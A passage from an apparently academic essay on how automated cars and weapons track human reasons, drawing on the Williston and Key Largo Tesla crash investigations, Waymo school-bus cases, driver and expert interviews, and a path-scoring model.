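Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single principal, excluding cases where several people share oversight of an agent or an institution acts as the principal. One person may still hold several roles. For example, a student may urgently need a professor's time on the day the professor's funder expects a report. The professor has to decide which comes first, and she can be asked to justify her decision.

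Suppose two professors run the group together and share an agent. One supervises the students and the other answers to the funder. If the agent gives the last free hour to the report, we can tell from their roles whose reason it followed, but neither role determines that the report should come first. Baum and colleagues hold that a principal and the company that supplied her agent can each be fully answerable for the same harm. Even if the same could be said of the two professors, that would not settle what their agent should do.

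Large organisations raise a further problem, because their demands may not come from any identifiable person. Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, gives the example of a financial adviser who can pass probation only by putting clients into high-risk investments against their interests. Many individually harmless decisions can combine to produce such a demand. An AI assistant that tracked it would be following a demand of the adviser's role that perhaps nobody chose. Collins argues that such roles often include an obligation to challenge what the organisation asks.

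### Reasons spread across an air strike

Military targeting divides reasons among many people even when no weapon is autonomous. *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) uses Merel Ekelhof's description of an air strike on a military compound. Before the mission, specialists prepare a briefing with the target's description and coordinates, an estimate of likely collateral damage, recommended weapons, points to aim at and a weather forecast. Legal and military experts check the target.

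The night is overcast, with heavy rain. The pilot flies within bombing range of the compound, and the onboard computer suggests when to release the bombs. The pilot authorises the release, and GPS guides the bombs to the target. Because of the weather, the pilot cannot see whether there are civilians nearby or properly assess the damage afterwards.

The pilot holds the most proximal reason, the intention to release the bombs now. The planners and commanders hold more distal ones, such as the aim of the mission and the need to limit civilian harm. The laws of war are even more distal and bind all of these people. Umbrello does not assign the reasons to people in quite this way, but he says that a weapon's design must reflect both the proximal and the distal intentions of the relevant people.

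Umbrello distinguishes two levels of control. At the operational level, the military controls a strike through planning, target checks and rules of engagement. At the design level, engineers make the weapon responsive to the reasons of the people who plan and order its use. He thinks both are necessary. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians within the limits that planners accepted, investigators can trace the deaths to the briefing. If the weapon exceeds those limits, they should also examine whether its designers made it responsive enough to the planners' intentions.

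Umbrello concludes that full autonomy need not be a problem if both levels are in order, since the pilot in Ekelhof's example already decides very little. One could equally conclude that the pilot has too little control. Umbrello also admits that planning may not be enough for weapons on the ground, where conditions can change quickly after the mission begins.

Circumstances can change even at a fixed target. Suppose a family takes shelter in the compound after the specialists have finished their estimate. Their presence is a strong normative reason not to release the bombs, but it motivates nobody, because the planners are done and the pilot cannot see through the clouds. A weapon that detected the family and aborted the attack would respond to a reason that nobody involved knew about, whereas one that followed only the intentions of the pilot and planners would kill the family. This supports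 Veluwenkamp's view.

The strike is a difficult case for the role-based reply, even though armies define roles more precisely than most organisations. The planners, lawyers, commanders and pilot each have their own duties, so there is no single principal. Umbrello suggests treating the military as one agent made up of many people, but Baum and colleagues also leave out institutional principals.

Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, imagines a drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote location. It predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds and prompts an operator to authorise a strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco argues that we should look beyond the operator to the weapon's designers and the planner who authorised strikes in remote areas.

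The drone did not track the operator's intention to fire, because the operator had not formed one. It stayed within the planner's permission, since the vehicle was still in a remote area. But if the planner had limited strikes to remote areas to protect civilians, the drone failed to track that reason. Somebody, perhaps a designer years earlier or the planner shortly before the mission, had also allowed the drone to fire without an answer.

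## What accident records show

Trabucco's drone, Lucy's car and the secretary agent are imaginary. Accident investigators work with real machines, and they can often establish to the second what a car and its driver did. But they do not try to determine whose reasons the car was following. Anyone who wants to know that has to infer it from the speeds, steering angles and warnings in the car's log.

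### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a man was driving a Tesla Model S from one job to the next along a divided highway near Williston, Florida. An oncoming lorry turned left across his lanes. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it, which tore off the roof and killed him.

The driver was using Autopilot, a set of Tesla features that includes Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, and a cruise control that slows down for vehicles ahead. Engineers class Autopilot as a "Level 2" system, meaning the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must watch the road the whole time.

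The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to find their causes, not to assign blame. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute journey. The car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time Autopilot was on. It once went nearly six minutes without detecting them.

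The car measured the driver's engagement by the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for long enough, it would display a message telling him to hold the wheel, then sound a chime, then sound a louder chime, and then display another message. If he still did nothing, it would stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. On this journey, the car displayed the first message seven times and sounded the first chime six times, but never sounded the louder one. The driver evidently touched the wheel each time, which reset the sequence.

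The car driver's last recorded action, almost two minutes before the crash, was to set the speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. The NTSB calculated that he and the lorry driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react. Neither the car's driver nor the car itself braked. The investigators found no sign of fatigue, alcohol or other drugs in the car's driver and could not determine why he was not paying attention.

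The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It added that Autopilot's design had contributed to this overreliance by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

### A missed lorry or a failed plan

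Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe this driver's intentions as conflicting, because he left the driving to the car but also meant to arrive safely. They accept that the sensors missed the lorry, but also fault the car for not detecting earlier that he was not ready to step in.

There is strong evidence for a simpler explanation, that the sensors missed a lorry and the driver's reasons need no further discussion. The car's data contain no trace of the lorry. Its emergency braking dealt with vehicles ahead in the same lane, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US, found that no manufacturer it contacted had yet designed such a system to brake for crossing traffic. NHTSA closed its own investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect.

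If this explanation is complete, the car failed to track a proximal reason, because a lorry across the road is a very immediate reason to brake. With better sensors, it would have braked without any more information about its driver's plans.

Better sensors could have prevented the crash, but so could restricting where Autosteer worked. Tesla's manual told owners to use it only on "highways and limited-access roads", and elsewhere specified roads with entry and exit ramps, where no traffic crosses. The road near Williston had junctions and private driveways. The car already used map data to classify roads, and it would have allowed a speed of up to 90 mph on this one. Tesla could have used the same data to disable Autosteer there. The car would have been no better at detecting lorries, but the driver would have had to steer and would probably have been watching the road.

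The sensor explanation therefore covers why the car did not brake at the last moment, while Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's account also covers the preceding half hour. If the driver had not cared about arriving safely but had behaved the same, the car would have driven exactly the same way throughout. By the counterfactual test, it was failing to track his plan even while the road was clear.

The rule about limited-access roads also suggests that distal reasons are not always harder to track. The rule is distal, since Tesla adopted it before the journey and meant it to apply to every journey, yet the car could have followed it fairly easily. Tesla relied on drivers to follow the rule, so this failure resulted from a design decision and not from an engineering difficulty.

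The log shows that the driver did react to the car's repeated requests, at least by touching the wheel. This counts against Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's suggestion that the car should have pulled over after he failed to react. The car already had a procedure for stopping if he didn't respond, but a touch was enough to prevent the stop. The car was detecting touch, which often accompanies attention, rather than attention itself, much as the image classifier detected snow instead of wolves. The NTSB called steering force "a poor surrogate" for a driver's engagement, because people drive mainly with their eyes.

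It is also hard to be sure whether the driver meant to hand over control. He had texted his sister that he was leaving for a job in North Carolina, so his plan to get there is well documented, and nobody doubts that he wanted to survive. But a driver who sets the speed himself and touches the wheel when prompted may believe he is still supervising the car.

### The Key Largo crash

In a later crash, the car did detect what was in front of it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his new Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Its cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph while Autosteer kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached down to get it.

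The road ended at a T-junction. The car passed a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car sounded no alarm and did not brake. About 66 seconds before the impact, it had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with a visual alert but no stated cause.

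A car can detect a vehicle without predicting a collision with it. Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that the Tahoe was parked well off the road and that no car in the world at the time could brake automatically for objects outside its lane. One of the plaintiffs' experts had stopped short of saying that the emergency braking should have activated. So a version of the sensor explanation is possible here too, though it concerns what the software did with the information rather than whether the car had it.

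Tesla also argued that no car would have stopped while its driver was "telling it to 'go'". This implies that a car should follow its driver's most proximal intention. Under Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two-rule algorithm, the car should have ignored the accelerator, because driving on conflicted with McGee's plan to get home safely.

Letting the pedal override the software makes sense because a driver may need to accelerate out of danger, or the software may brake for an obstacle that isn't there. But McGee presumably pressed the pedal to go faster along the road, not to drive through the junction at its end. By the time he reached the junction, he was looking for his phone, and his foot's position was poor evidence of what he wanted the car to do.

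In Texas, a Tesla hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. This finding also does not establish what the driver was trying to do.

McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that it was his job to notice stop signs. But he also said he had expected it to stop for a parked car. In terms of the tracing condition, he accepted responsibility for the car but overestimated its abilities.

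### The trial and the appeal

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Benavides Leon's family and Angulo alleged that Autopilot's design was faulty because it worked on a road it was not meant for, checked the driver's hands instead of his attention, and did not brake for objects outside its lane. The complaint about braking concerns a proximal reason, the vehicle straight ahead, while the complaint about the road concerns a distal one, the limit Tesla had set for every journey. The complaint about attention falls somewhere between them, since it concerns whether the driver was ready to act on any reason.

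In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The award does not establish which of the alleged faults persuaded the jury. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and business groups including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed briefs supporting it in July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla believes a pre-trial agreement would reduce the amount to $172 million.

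A verdict is weak evidence of which reasons a car tracked, because jurors decide whether a product was defective and who should pay, and their answer depends heavily on the driver's conduct. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the jury in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash cleared Tesla; the driver had been drinking.

The Key Largo evidence also did not settle what would have happened without Autopilot. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have looked down for his phone anyway, and that other drivers have run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. One of them thought Tesla's later, stricter monitoring would "probably" have prevented the crash, because the car would have suspended McGee's use of Autopilot that day.

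### Robotaxis and school buses

Both Teslas had a driver who was supposed to be watching the road, but a robotaxi has none. If it breaks a traffic rule, no driver has chosen to break the rule or failed to notice the violation.

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In 2025, a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for such a bus in Atlanta and then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation that October. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year, several of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a software recall in December, and the NTSB opened its own investigation the next month.

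The rule about school buses applies even when no child is in sight, because a child may step out from in front of the bus. A car could stop for every child it detected and still violate the rule every time it met a bus. The Atlanta case is closer to what Baum and colleagues describe than either Tesla crash is. The car slowed, steered around the bus and hit nobody, but it failed to follow a public norm that exists to protect children.

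The sensor explanation may still be right for some of these cases. Waymo said that the car in Atlanta had approached the bus from an angle at which the lights and stop arm were not visible to it. The same problem is less likely to explain all 19 cases in Austin, but each could have had its own cause, such as a software error in detecting whether the lights were flashing.

It is also debatable whether the reason to stop is distal. The norm is broad and permanent, but an extended stop arm is a signal to stop now, much like a red light. As with the child and the solid line, the answer depends on how one describes the reason.

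### Whose reasons the cars followed

The table lists the main reasons in each case. Investigators did not ask who held each reason, so those entries are partly a matter of judgement.

| Case | Reason | Who held it | Did the car track it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | Let the car steer at 74 mph | Driver | Yes |
| Williston | Brake for the crossing lorry | Everyone on the road | No |
| Williston | Arrive safely at the next job | Driver | No |
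| Williston | Keep to the 65 mph limit | State of Florida | No |
| Williston | Use Autosteer only on limited-access roads | Tesla | No |
| Key Largo | Go faster than 45 mph | McGee | Yes |
| Key Largo | Avoid the Tahoe and the people beside it | McGee and the two people | No |
| Key Largo | Get home safely | McGee | No |
| Key Largo | Stop at the stop sign | State of Florida | No |
| Key Largo | Use Autosteer only on limited-access roads | Tesla | No |
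| Atlanta | Continue the journey | Waymo and any passenger | Yes |
| Atlanta | Avoid hitting the children | Everyone on the road | Apparently |
| Atlanta | Stay stopped for the school bus | State of Georgia | No |

Whether the Tesla crashes fit the asymmetry depends on what counts as a proximal reason. If only the driver's commands count, both cars tracked proximal reasons well but failed to track distal ones. If reasons arising from traffic also count, as Baum and colleagues hold, both cars failed to track proximal reasons too, because neither braked for the vehicle it was about to hit.

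An answer of "no" can also hide differences of degree. Earlier in the Williston journey, on an undivided road, Autopilot limited the car to 5 mph over the speed limit. On the highway where the crash happened, it allowed 25 mph over. The car therefore largely disregarded information about the speed limit on the highway, although it had used that information earlier in the journey.

### Driver monitoring since 2016

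Tesla changed Autopilot's warnings four months after the Williston crash. On a main road at more than 45 mph, the car now displayed its first warning after two minutes without hands on the wheel, or three if it was following another vehicle. A driver warned on three separate occasions lost Autosteer for an hour or until he restarted the car.

McGee's record shows that a driver could easily get around such a lockout. In the three months he owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued with Autopilot on. On his last journey, he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another when he crashed. Tesla recorded all of this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

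Other manufacturers were already starting to monitor drivers with cameras. The NTSB noted that the 2018 Cadillac CT6 used infrared light to track the position of the driver's head, and that Toyota had an eye-tracking system in its Lexus cars. Regulators also shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel. A United Nations rule that the NTSB expected to take effect in early 2018 called for lane-keeping systems to warn drivers after 15 seconds and switch off after a minute. Since July 2024, EU rules have also required new models to warn drivers who look away from the road for too long, and this requirement was due to cover all new cars from July 2026.

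In the United States, NHTSA concluded after a long investigation that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention and appropriate use". Tesla responded with a recall in December 2023 but still did not confine Autosteer to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA was later investigating whether the recall was adequate when it counted 20 crashes since the recall update, according to a letter cited by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

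Tracking a driver's eyes with a camera gives better evidence of attention than measuring force on the wheel, though a person can look at the road while thinking about something else. Monitoring also supports Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's claim that engineers can design a car to respond to a distal reason. A car that slows when its driver looks away helps her arrive safely, even though it has no information about where she is going or what she values. But this works only for reasons that nearly every driver shares, so it would not help a car follow one person's particular plan. Monitoring is also no use in a robotaxi, which has no driver.

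### Why case reports cannot give a rate

Investigators start from a crash, so they rarely see the journeys on which a car failed to respond to the same reasons and nothing happened. McGee's 23 strikeouts are an exception, and they came to light only because he later hit somebody. Accident records also omit most failures that do no damage, such as a car that takes its passenger to the wrong town or responds slightly late to the brake pedal. The records therefore cannot be used to tell whether distal failures are more common than proximal ones.

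Hindsight adds to the difficulty. After a fatal crash, the driver's wish to arrive safely is plainly the reason that mattered most, so it is natural to describe the crash as a failure to track that wish. If the lorry driver had waited, nobody would have examined the same 41 minutes of driving for a failure.

A crash rate depends on both the number of crashes and the amount of driving. Both figures are available for the road near Williston. About 8,800 vehicles a day used it in 2015, and a ten-mile stretch had 84 crashes in five years, four of them fatal. If traffic was the same along the whole stretch and in every year, vehicles drove about 160 million miles there, with one crash every 1.9 million miles and one fatal crash every 40 million.

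Nobody could do the same calculation for Autopilot from public records. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that manufacturers report the miles driven with such systems switched on, because nobody could work out the effect on safety without them. In 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes, but not the miles. Its count of 20 crashes after the recall could therefore reflect a high rate or a low one. Even a known rate would need to be compared with driving on similar roads, since people use Autopilot more on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads.

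Mileage would still not be enough to measure how often a car fails to track a distal reason. That requires counting every occasion on which the reason called for different behaviour, including those on which the car responded correctly. Austin's school buses come closest to allowing such a count, because their cameras record vehicles passing the stop arm whether or not anyone gets hurt. But calculating a failure rate from the 19 violations also requires knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met. The rate would be nearly 50% if they had met 40 buses, but less than 0.5% if they had met 4,000.

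## What interviews with experts and drivers show

Crash investigators could only infer what the driver near Williston wanted from his car, but researchers can ask other drivers directly, including about journeys that ended safely. Lucas Suryana, a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, and several colleagues interviewed experts about which reasons an automated car should respond to. They also analysed interviews in which Tesla drivers described how their cars behaved.

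### Thirteen kinds of reason

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts online, twelve from academia and six from industry. All but one came from the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. To find normative reasons in Veluwenkamp's sense, the researchers asked what an automated car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and which moral aspects mattered.

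They sorted the answers into 13 categories, such as safety, efficiency, fairness and comfort. They also placed each category on one or more of four levels, which were Michon's three levels of driving and a fourth for norms and values.

| Level | Examples of what experts wanted from the car |
|---|---|
| Normative | Obey traffic law; protect people equally, whatever their wealth |
| Strategic | Respect a passenger's wish to arrive sooner; plan for sensor failure |
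| Tactical | Leave extra room where visibility is poor; avoid harsh braking |
| Operational | Monitor the road continuously; give clear warning before the driver has to take over |

Safety was the only category that came up at all four levels. One expert thought cars should keep pace with the surrounding traffic if that was safer than obeying the speed limit, while another wanted them to detect sudden obstructions early. Safety therefore has no single place on the proximity scale, much as the reason to swerve around a child could count as near or far.

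Some of the norms were local and unwritten, which would make them hard for a car to track. One expert said Dutch cyclists usually keep going unless a pedestrian clearly commits to entering the road. In California, people might consider the same behaviour improper.

In the doctoral dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) reports how well the coders agreed before they discussed their differences. The measure, Cohen's kappa, is 1 if two coders agree completely and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. One pair of coders reached 0.77 for moral reasons, and one pair 0.62 for tactical reasons, but agreement was only 0.11 to 0.22 for strategic reasons and 0 to 0.18 for operational reasons.

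Kappa can be low just because a category is rare, and the experts gave few operational reasons. Even so, the coders, who knew the theory well, often disagreed about which level a reason belonged to. An engineer who wanted a car to rank reasons by distance would face the same difficulty. The coders settled their disagreements in a meeting afterwards, which a car could not do.

Suryana regards the interviews as empirical evidence for ordering reasons by proximity. They do show that experts care about many kinds of reasons. However, the researchers took the four levels from earlier theory and sorted the answers into them, so finding reasons at every level does not show that the experts themselves think in these levels.

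### Stuck behind a cyclist

The researchers then showed the experts a video. A passenger in an automated car has an important meeting and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if the car maintains its speed. The car catches up with a cyclist travelling half as fast. It is not allowed to cross the solid double yellow lines into the opposite lane. That lane is currently empty, but no safe passing zone is in sight.

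Experts who predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the traffic rule and safety. Others predicted an overtake, often because they expected the human driver to lose patience and take over. Some also said what the car *should* do. Only one of them, the only one with a legal background, wanted it to stay behind. The others argued that a car close behind can make a cyclist anxious, or that it holds up traffic, frustrates people and increases emissions.

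Suryana and colleagues asked what the people in the video would do and why. The only opinions about what the car should do came from experts who volunteered them, so these answers do not show that the experts as a group favored overtaking.

A later question did ask the experts for a judgement. They had to rank three people by importance: a passenger who wants to pass, a cyclist who wants a safe distance from the car, and a road policymaker who wants both to keep to their lanes for everyone's safety. One expert refused, arguing that legal and safety obligations should decide the matter. Suryana reports that 12 of the other 17 put the cyclist first and five put the policymaker first. Nobody put the passenger first or the cyclist last, which leaves three possible orders, and the number of experts who chose each can be worked out from the published totals.

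| Order of importance | Experts | Option that serves the first two |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist, passenger, policymaker | 7 | Overtake in the opposite lane |
| Cyclist, policymaker, passenger | 5 | Stay behind |
| Policymaker, cyclist, passenger | 5 | Stay behind |

The last column follows the questionnaire's description of the options. Staying behind and using the opposite lane both give the cyclist space, but staying behind also respects the lines, while using the opposite lane gets the passenger to work on time. On this reading, ten of the 17 rankings favour staying behind, although most of the experts who volunteered an opinion wanted the car to overtake.

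An expert could consistently hold both views, for example by thinking that the passenger matters least but a careful overtake harms nobody. It would also help to know how the experts themselves chose between the options. Suryana and colleagues asked them this in the questionnaire but left the answers for later work.

### Obeying a rule and missing its purpose

The overtaking case looks like the reverse of the asymmetry. A car that stays behind the cyclist follows a distal norm but goes against more proximal reasons. The passenger wants to pass now, and the cyclist may want the car to stop following. The car could easily overtake if the rule allowed it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two-rule algorithm would keep it behind the cyclist too. Suryana also uses this case to test software that scores planned paths.

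It is less clear that the car serves distal reasons well. The passenger wants to pass in order to reach a meeting, which is part of a plan for the day. The policymaker put the lines there to keep people safe. Some experts thought a long wait could create risks by disrupting traffic. If they are right, the car obeys the rule but fails to track the value behind it, which is a failure to serve a distal reason. If the wait is harmless, the car fails only the passenger and perhaps the cyclist, and the case is a genuine but mild reversal.

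The law may also remove the conflict. One expert pointed out that drivers in Britain are allowed to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph.

The researchers' advice became stricter between the two versions. In 2025, Suryana and colleagues proposed that cars should act pragmatically when strict obedience to the rules gets in the way of comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, as long as safety is fully maintained. In the dissertation, Suryana adds that any departure from the rules should serve the public good, not just the convenience of the people in the car. Under this condition, the cyclist's discomfort might justify crossing the lines, but the meeting alone would not.

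Both versions rest on what experts said about an imaginary car. The interviews show which reasons the experts think a car should follow, and that they disagree about how to rank them. The interviews contain no evidence about how often real cars get stuck behind cyclists or what the cyclists would prefer.

### What Tesla drivers said about safety and trust

*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) draws on interviews with 103 Tesla drivers who had access to Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta. This software could change lanes and turn at junctions in cities, but the driver had to supervise it constantly. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average and included open questions, such as when drivers felt unsafe.

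Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched the 99 usable transcripts for passages in which words for a driving task, such as "brake", appeared close to words such as "safe" or "trust". They then judged how the driver felt about what the car did, and whether it was what the driver had expected. If it was, they counted the driver's reason as tracked. The table combines their counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane.

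| Driver's attitude | Reason tracked | Reason not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

Drivers never felt unsafe when the car did what they expected, but this result comes partly from the method. A driver who complains that the car braked dangerously for no reason is reporting both a failed expectation and feeling unsafe at once, and the researchers had no separate evidence for either.

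The 15 cases in which drivers felt safe or trusted the car despite a failed expectation are more informative. One driver kept a foot near the accelerator almost all the time, ready to override any sudden braking, and felt very safe as a result. That confidence came from being able to correct the car, not from the car's behaviour. A driver's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a car tracks reasons well.

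Another driver was impressed when Autopilot moved into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. Suryana and colleagues counted this as a failure to track the driver's reasons, because the car had done something unexpected. On Veluwenkamp's account it could be a success, since the car may have responded to a fact that favoured changing lanes and that the driver had not yet noticed. The expert study looked for normative reasons, while the Tesla study measured expectations, so the same behaviour could count as tracking in one but not the other.

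Even when the car did what a driver expected, an interview cannot show that its behaviour depended on what the driver wanted. One driver felt completely safe because the car had braked faster than the driver could when the vehicle in front stopped suddenly. The car would presumably have braked just as hard for somebody who did not mind a collision, but only the counterfactual test could show whether it would. The interview does establish that this driver wanted the car to stop, which a log of speeds and braking could not prove on its own.

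### Where the reported failures lie

Of the 61 reasons that the cars failed to track, 35 concerned braking, 14 accelerating, nine changing lanes and three keeping in lane. All of these failures are at the proximal end, but Suryana and colleagues looked only for tactical and operational reasons, so they would not have counted a complaint about a badly chosen route. The count is therefore not good evidence against the asymmetry.

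The numbers also measure what people talked about, and a car that brakes hard for no visible reason is memorable. They don't measure what share of braking manoeuvres went wrong, or whether plans failed more often than commands. They do show that drivers had many complaints about how their cars handled proximal reasons, which is a reason not to assume that this part of the problem was already solved.

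One driver's complaint resembles the cyclist case. The driver said limiting acceleration during lane changes might make sense "in kind of a textbook way" but did not match how people drive. If engineers had set that limit as a general precaution, the car's behavior reflected a reason they had settled on long before the journey and failed to respond to the traffic around it.

Some drivers did mention broader plans, and the examples Suryana quotes are mostly favourable. One had used Autopilot for 99% of the highway driving on a 7,500-mile round trip between Connecticut and California, and called it nearly flawless. Another, who is blind on the right side, doubted they could get through Atlanta without it. But the interviewers recruited mainly through Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had used safety scores to help decide who could have FSD Beta, so the sample probably included few drivers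 who had given up on the software.

Interviewers can ask about distal reasons more directly. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) asked 17 people who had used Tesla's software for at least six months why they chose it over driving manually. If interviewers also asked about journeys on which the car had defeated that purpose, they would learn about failed plans as well as failed braking.

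### Drivers and the manufacturer

The dissertation analyses the 99 interviews a second time to compare drivers' expectations with Tesla's. Suryana treats the driver as close to the car's behaviour and the manufacturer as distant from it. The analysis covers four safety features: emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping. A feature met Tesla's expectations if it worked as the company said it should, and it met the driver's if the driver felt safe or trusted it.

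Suryana lists 14 situations that drivers described. The car met both the driver's and Tesla's expectations in five of them, neither's in six, and only Tesla's in three. In one of those three, the car warned of a collision with a vehicle turning some 200 metres ahead, and the driver found the warning unnecessary. In another, the car stayed in its lane but passed uncomfortably close to parked vehicles.

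If the reasons of distant people were harder to track, the pattern should be reversed. However, a distant person can have a narrow reason. Tesla's expectation that a car will brake for an obstacle is about as narrow as the driver's, and Suryana classifies both as tactical. The comparison therefore tests the effect of people's distance, not of how distal their reasons are.

The combination may also be missing simply because everything the researchers knew about the features' performance came from drivers. Suppose a blind-spot monitor fails to detect a motorcycle that the driver doesn't see either, and nothing happens. The driver still feels safe and has no failure to report, although the monitor has not done what Tesla designed it to do.

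### Hands on the wheel

The same interviews contain evidence about tracing, the condition that somebody understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Tesla told FSD Beta users to keep their hands on the wheel and pay constant attention, and warned that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Suryana found that 39 drivers mentioned driving with both hands on the wheel and 13 with one hand. Nineteen agreed that they had to stay in control of the car and remain responsible for it.

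In practice, some drivers supervised the car less closely. One rested both hands under the wheel on quiet highways and jiggled it whenever a prompt appeared. Another kept one hand on the wheel because its weight was enough to register on the sensor. As in the Williston crash, the car was detecting force on the wheel, and drivers had learned to supply it. A third driver admitted no longer paying full attention on familiar roads. Suryana concludes that growing trust can make drivers complacent even though they know supervising the car is their job.

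The clearest failure to follow a distal reason in the Tesla interviews involves the manufacturer's instruction to stay alert on every journey. Some drivers followed it only as far as the prompts required. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count the driver as part of the driving system, so on their account the system failed to track the instruction. But the drivers were the part that ignored it, so the failure is not evidence that software has difficulty following distal reasons.

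Many drivers said their alertness depended on which software they were using, and several reported paying closer attention with FSD Beta than with Autopilot. In one of the propositions accompanying the dissertation, Suryana concludes that drivers will keep feeling responsible only if they constantly perceive the situation as potentially hazardous.

The interviews are not strong enough to support the word "only". Some drivers used Autopilot on quiet highways and FSD Beta in cities, so the roads may explain part of the difference in attention. Several drivers valued the software because it left them less tired after a long journey. Under the proposal, they would lose much of that benefit because they would have to expect a mistake at every moment.

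## What models and experiments with automated driving show

Simulations can show how a car would have behaved if its driver had wanted something else, which interviews cannot. Researchers can change one reason and keep the road, the traffic and the car the same. Suryana and various colleagues at Delft have scored a simulated car's planned paths with formulas, had AI models choose a manoeuvre, and put drivers in a simulator where the car sometimes steers towards a motorcycle.

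### Scoring a planned path

An automated car usually compares several planned paths for the next few seconds and picks the one with the lowest penalty, where longer or jerkier paths get higher penalties. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) add a score for how well each path serves the people it affects. Their example is again a car stuck behind a cyclist on a road with a line the car may not cross. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable.

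Each person's score is 1 when the car fully satisfies the reason. Beyond a certain limit, the score is e^(−0.2*x*), where *x* is the number of metres or seconds past the limit, so each further metre or second reduces the score by about 18%. The limits in this table come from Suryana's dissertation, which uses the same functions.

| Reason | Score is 1 if | Otherwise *x* is |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker: keep to the lane | The car is on its own side | Metres over the line |
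| Driver: save time | The car is over 12 m from the cyclist, or has been closer for under 10 seconds | Seconds beyond 10 |
| Cyclist: safety | The car is over 8 m away | Metres short of 8 |
| Cyclist: comfort | The car is over 8 m away, or has been closer for under 5 seconds | Seconds beyond 5 |

Multiplying the safety and comfort scores gives the cyclist's score. The software then averages each person's score over the whole path and combines the three averages:

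score of the path = *B* × (*w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + *w*₃*S*₃)

Here *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the averages for the policymaker, driver and cyclist, and the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ add up to 1. *B* is a "balance" term meant to prevent engineers from leaving anyone out. It is 1 if the weights are equal and 0 if any weight is 0.

*B* is the product of two factors. The first is calculated by dividing the root-mean-square difference between the actual weights and equal weights by the square root of the sum of the squared equal weights, then subtracting the result from 1. The second is the smallest ratio of an actual weight to an equal one. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, this gives 0.673 × 0.6, or about 0.40, although Suryana and colleagues report 0.487.

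Despite its name, the balance term cannot change which path the car chooses, because it depends only on the weights and so multiplies every path's score by the same number. If an engineer gave the policymaker a weight of 1%, all the scores would shrink, but the car would still choose almost as if the policymaker did not exist. With a weight of exactly 0, every path would score 0 and the car would have no basis for choosing.

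### Four ways to deal with a cyclist

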